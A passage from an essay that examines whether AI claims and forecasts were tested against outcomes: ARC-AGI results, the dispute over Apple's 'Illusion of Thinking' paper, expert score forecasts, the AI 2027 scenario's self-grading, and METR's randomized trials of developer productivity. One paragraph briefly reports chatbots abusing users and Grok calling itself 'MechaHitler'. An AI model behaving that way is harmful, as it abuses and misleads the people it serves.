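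By Lakatos's standard, the new versions did more than protect a claim from refutation, because each tested a new expectation that could have failed. If o3 had scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's prediction would have been wrong. The hypothesis about action efficiency did fail, and the people who held it announced the failure themselves. However, they describe the hypothesis in retrospect, and a statement dated before the test would have been better evidence of what they expected.

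No solved benchmark can refute the broader claim that "people can easily learn something that AI still can't", because it requires only that some such task exists. ARC Prize could change this by adding a deadline. For example, it could promise to publish, before the end of 2027, a test that ordinary people can pass and on which every available AI system scores below 10%. If it tried and failed, it would have to admit that the gap had become very hard to find.

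There is also disagreement about what the puzzles measure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that visual puzzles like ARC's mainly test abstraction from what the solver sees, while science and mathematics depend more on conceptual abstraction, in which people group things by features they cannot see, such as their function. If this is right, success on ARC is weak evidence of general abstraction, and the low scores before 2024 were never good evidence that language models lacked the abstraction needed for mathematics. Sol's results fit this objection. The model had solved long-standing mathematical problems, and OpenAI was puzzled that it did so badly on ARC-AGI-3.

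### Reasoning or typing?

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, made a more sweeping claim about reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The researchers compared pairs of similar models with and without this reasoning, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust, for example by adding disks or blocks.

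Shojaee and colleagues found that the results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. They concluded that reasoning only delays the collapse, and that both kinds of model have the same "fundamental limitations".

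Whether the zeros support this conclusion depends on what a model had to do to get a puzzle right. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move took ten tokens to write, the answer for fifteen disks would need more than 300,000 tokens, even if the model used the right method.

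*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that the models partly recognised their own output limits, that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. An automatic scorer would mark every answer to an impossible puzzle wrong. The human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and thanks readers for finding mistakes in an earlier draft. Readers can still check the main objections by counting moves and looking for solutions.

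The objections do not explain every failure. Shojaee and colleagues reported that one reasoning model also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, far too few to reach an output limit. Carrying out a long procedure without mistakes is also a useful ability, so a model that can describe the method for fifteen disks but cannot follow it reliably has a real weakness, even if the ability it lacks should not be called "reasoning".

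The two sides could have agreed on an experiment that kept only the solvable puzzles and asked each model for a short program that prints the moves. Scores on the large puzzles should stay near zero if the limit lies in the model's understanding, but rise sharply if it lies in writing out the moves. The reply recommends similar changes, including checking that puzzles are solvable and accepting solutions in other forms. But "fundamental limitations" was an interpretation of scores the researchers already had, and the two sides had not agreed on a result that would show it was wrong. Critics could therefore dispute the test, and defenders could point to failures the critics had not explained.

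### Forecasts with a date and a number

A forecast of a benchmark score names the test, the date and the number, so anybody can compare it with the outcome. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict scores for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results for five benchmarks, listing the best scores at the time of the survey and again after OpenAI announced o3:

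| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | No change given | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | No change given | 60% | 72.6% |
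| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were nearly exact for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. The same forecasters did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the result was $30.4 billion.

The missed forecast on SWE-bench Verified shows how a faulty test can make a forecast hard to grade. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty problems had kept scores near 80%, citing error rates of 5% to 10%. However, OpenAI's later audit implied that a model could fairly score at most about 83.6%. If so, a model could have reached 88% only by luck or by having seen some of the answers, and nobody can tell from the miss whether the forecasters overestimated the models or the benchmark.

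In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It had found the same tendency earlier on three other benchmarks.

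The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true accuracy of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and a lucky result is more likely when the question counts the best score among many models. A reader commented on the institute's post that before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those four models combined.

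One high score does not refute a median forecast either, because a forecaster whose median is 14% expects the result to be higher half the time. The experts would have ruled something out only if they had given a score they thought very unlikely to be exceeded, such as one with a 5% chance. Repeated misses in the same direction would count against them, so the institute's earlier results are better evidence than this one score.

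### A scenario graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people during 2027. In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

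The clearest miss was again SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. METR's time horizons for coding grew at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published by the group behind the scenario. That graph contained an error, and the pace was 104% of that in the corrected version. The group reported both figures.

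The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged categories of prediction because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group's method made its scenario look less accurate, so the choice was hardly self-serving, but stating the method in April 2025 would have prevented any later choice.

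The predictions made in words were harder to grade. The group had predicted in its scenario that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots abused their users, unless a user prompted the behaviour. It left open whether an episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" counted, because users had only partly prompted it. The group judged most of its other verbal predictions to be on pace, but it was grading its own predictions without an agreed standard.

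The group kept the scenario's sequence of events but slowed it down. At 65% of the original pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Slowing the pace can accommodate almost any delay, so it could become a way to protect the scenario from any result. For now, it has produced new dates that may also prove wrong. The group admits that even at the end of 2026 it will probably be hard to say with confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

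One of its revisions came from a different kind of test, METR's trial of software developers. The scenario had estimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that this estimate had been too high because METR had not yet published the trial.

### Programmers who expected to be faster

High scores on coding benchmarks suggest that AI should save programmers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this for METR between February and June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They paid 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects $150 an hour to take part.

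1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, submitted it for the project's usual review, and reported the time spent.

The researchers measured the change in average time:

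S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI not allowed] − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The developers forecast an S of −24%, 34 economists forecast −39%, and 54 machine learning experts forecast −38%. An S of zero or above would have clearly contradicted all three forecasts. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several.

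Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, whereas they had expected it to take about 46. After the study, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, only slightly less than they had predicted.

METR's 95% interval for the slowdown runs from +2% to +39%, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is not overwhelming. The trial refutes the expected speed-up much more firmly, because the forecasts lie far outside the interval. The estimate also corrects for task difficulty. The uncorrected averages differ by 34%, partly because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

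Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complicated code. The tools were unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions) and lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors share. Becker and colleagues stress that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers reported their own times, though screen recordings provided a partial check.

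Their preliminary work on AI agents suggests one reason why benchmark scores didn't match usefulness. Agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. Such an attempt would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code works, but the project's reviewers would send it back.

### The follow-up that developers avoided

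METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. METR (2026) reports that the estimate for the original developers changed from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The estimate for the new recruits was a 4% speed-up, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so the tools may have had no effect on either group's speed.

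METR does not trust these figures. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

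The trial probably misses much of AI's benefit because developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 90% of the time on two and 10% on the other eight, an average saving of 26%. If she leaves out the two, the trial will find a saving of only 10%. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR now thinks AI probably did speed up open-source developers by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

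METR has since tried other methods. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times, but the value of people's work rose by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back their favourite tasks, because everyone had the same one. But the pilot compares two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

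### Which claims gave way

The claims that people gave up outright were narrow and numerical. ARC Prize dropped its expectation about action efficiency, and the AI Futures Project accepted that it had been wrong about SWE-bench Verified and about how much AI helped researchers in early 2025. People revised their broader claims instead. Chollet limited his argument about language models to those that did not work like o3, and the AI Futures Project slowed its scenario down. The argument over *The Illusion of Thinking* was the hardest to settle, and also the one in which the two sides had not agreed on what would count as a failure.

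This pattern suggests that it helps to state in advance which result would count against a claim, but there are other explanations. Conceding one number is easy when the larger view survives, and people who publish predictions that others can grade may be more willing than most to admit mistakes. The developers in METR's trial had written down a forecast for every task, but they still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, and the correction came from someone else measuring the hours.

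A fairer test would start with a random sample of claims from papers and company announcements in a single year. Judges who did not know the outcomes would record whether each claim's authors had named a result that would count against it. Two years later, other judges would check which claims had failed and what their authors had said about the failure. Comparing claims of similar breadth would show whether naming such a result makes people more likely to admit they were wrong, or whether they name one mainly when being wrong would matter little to them.
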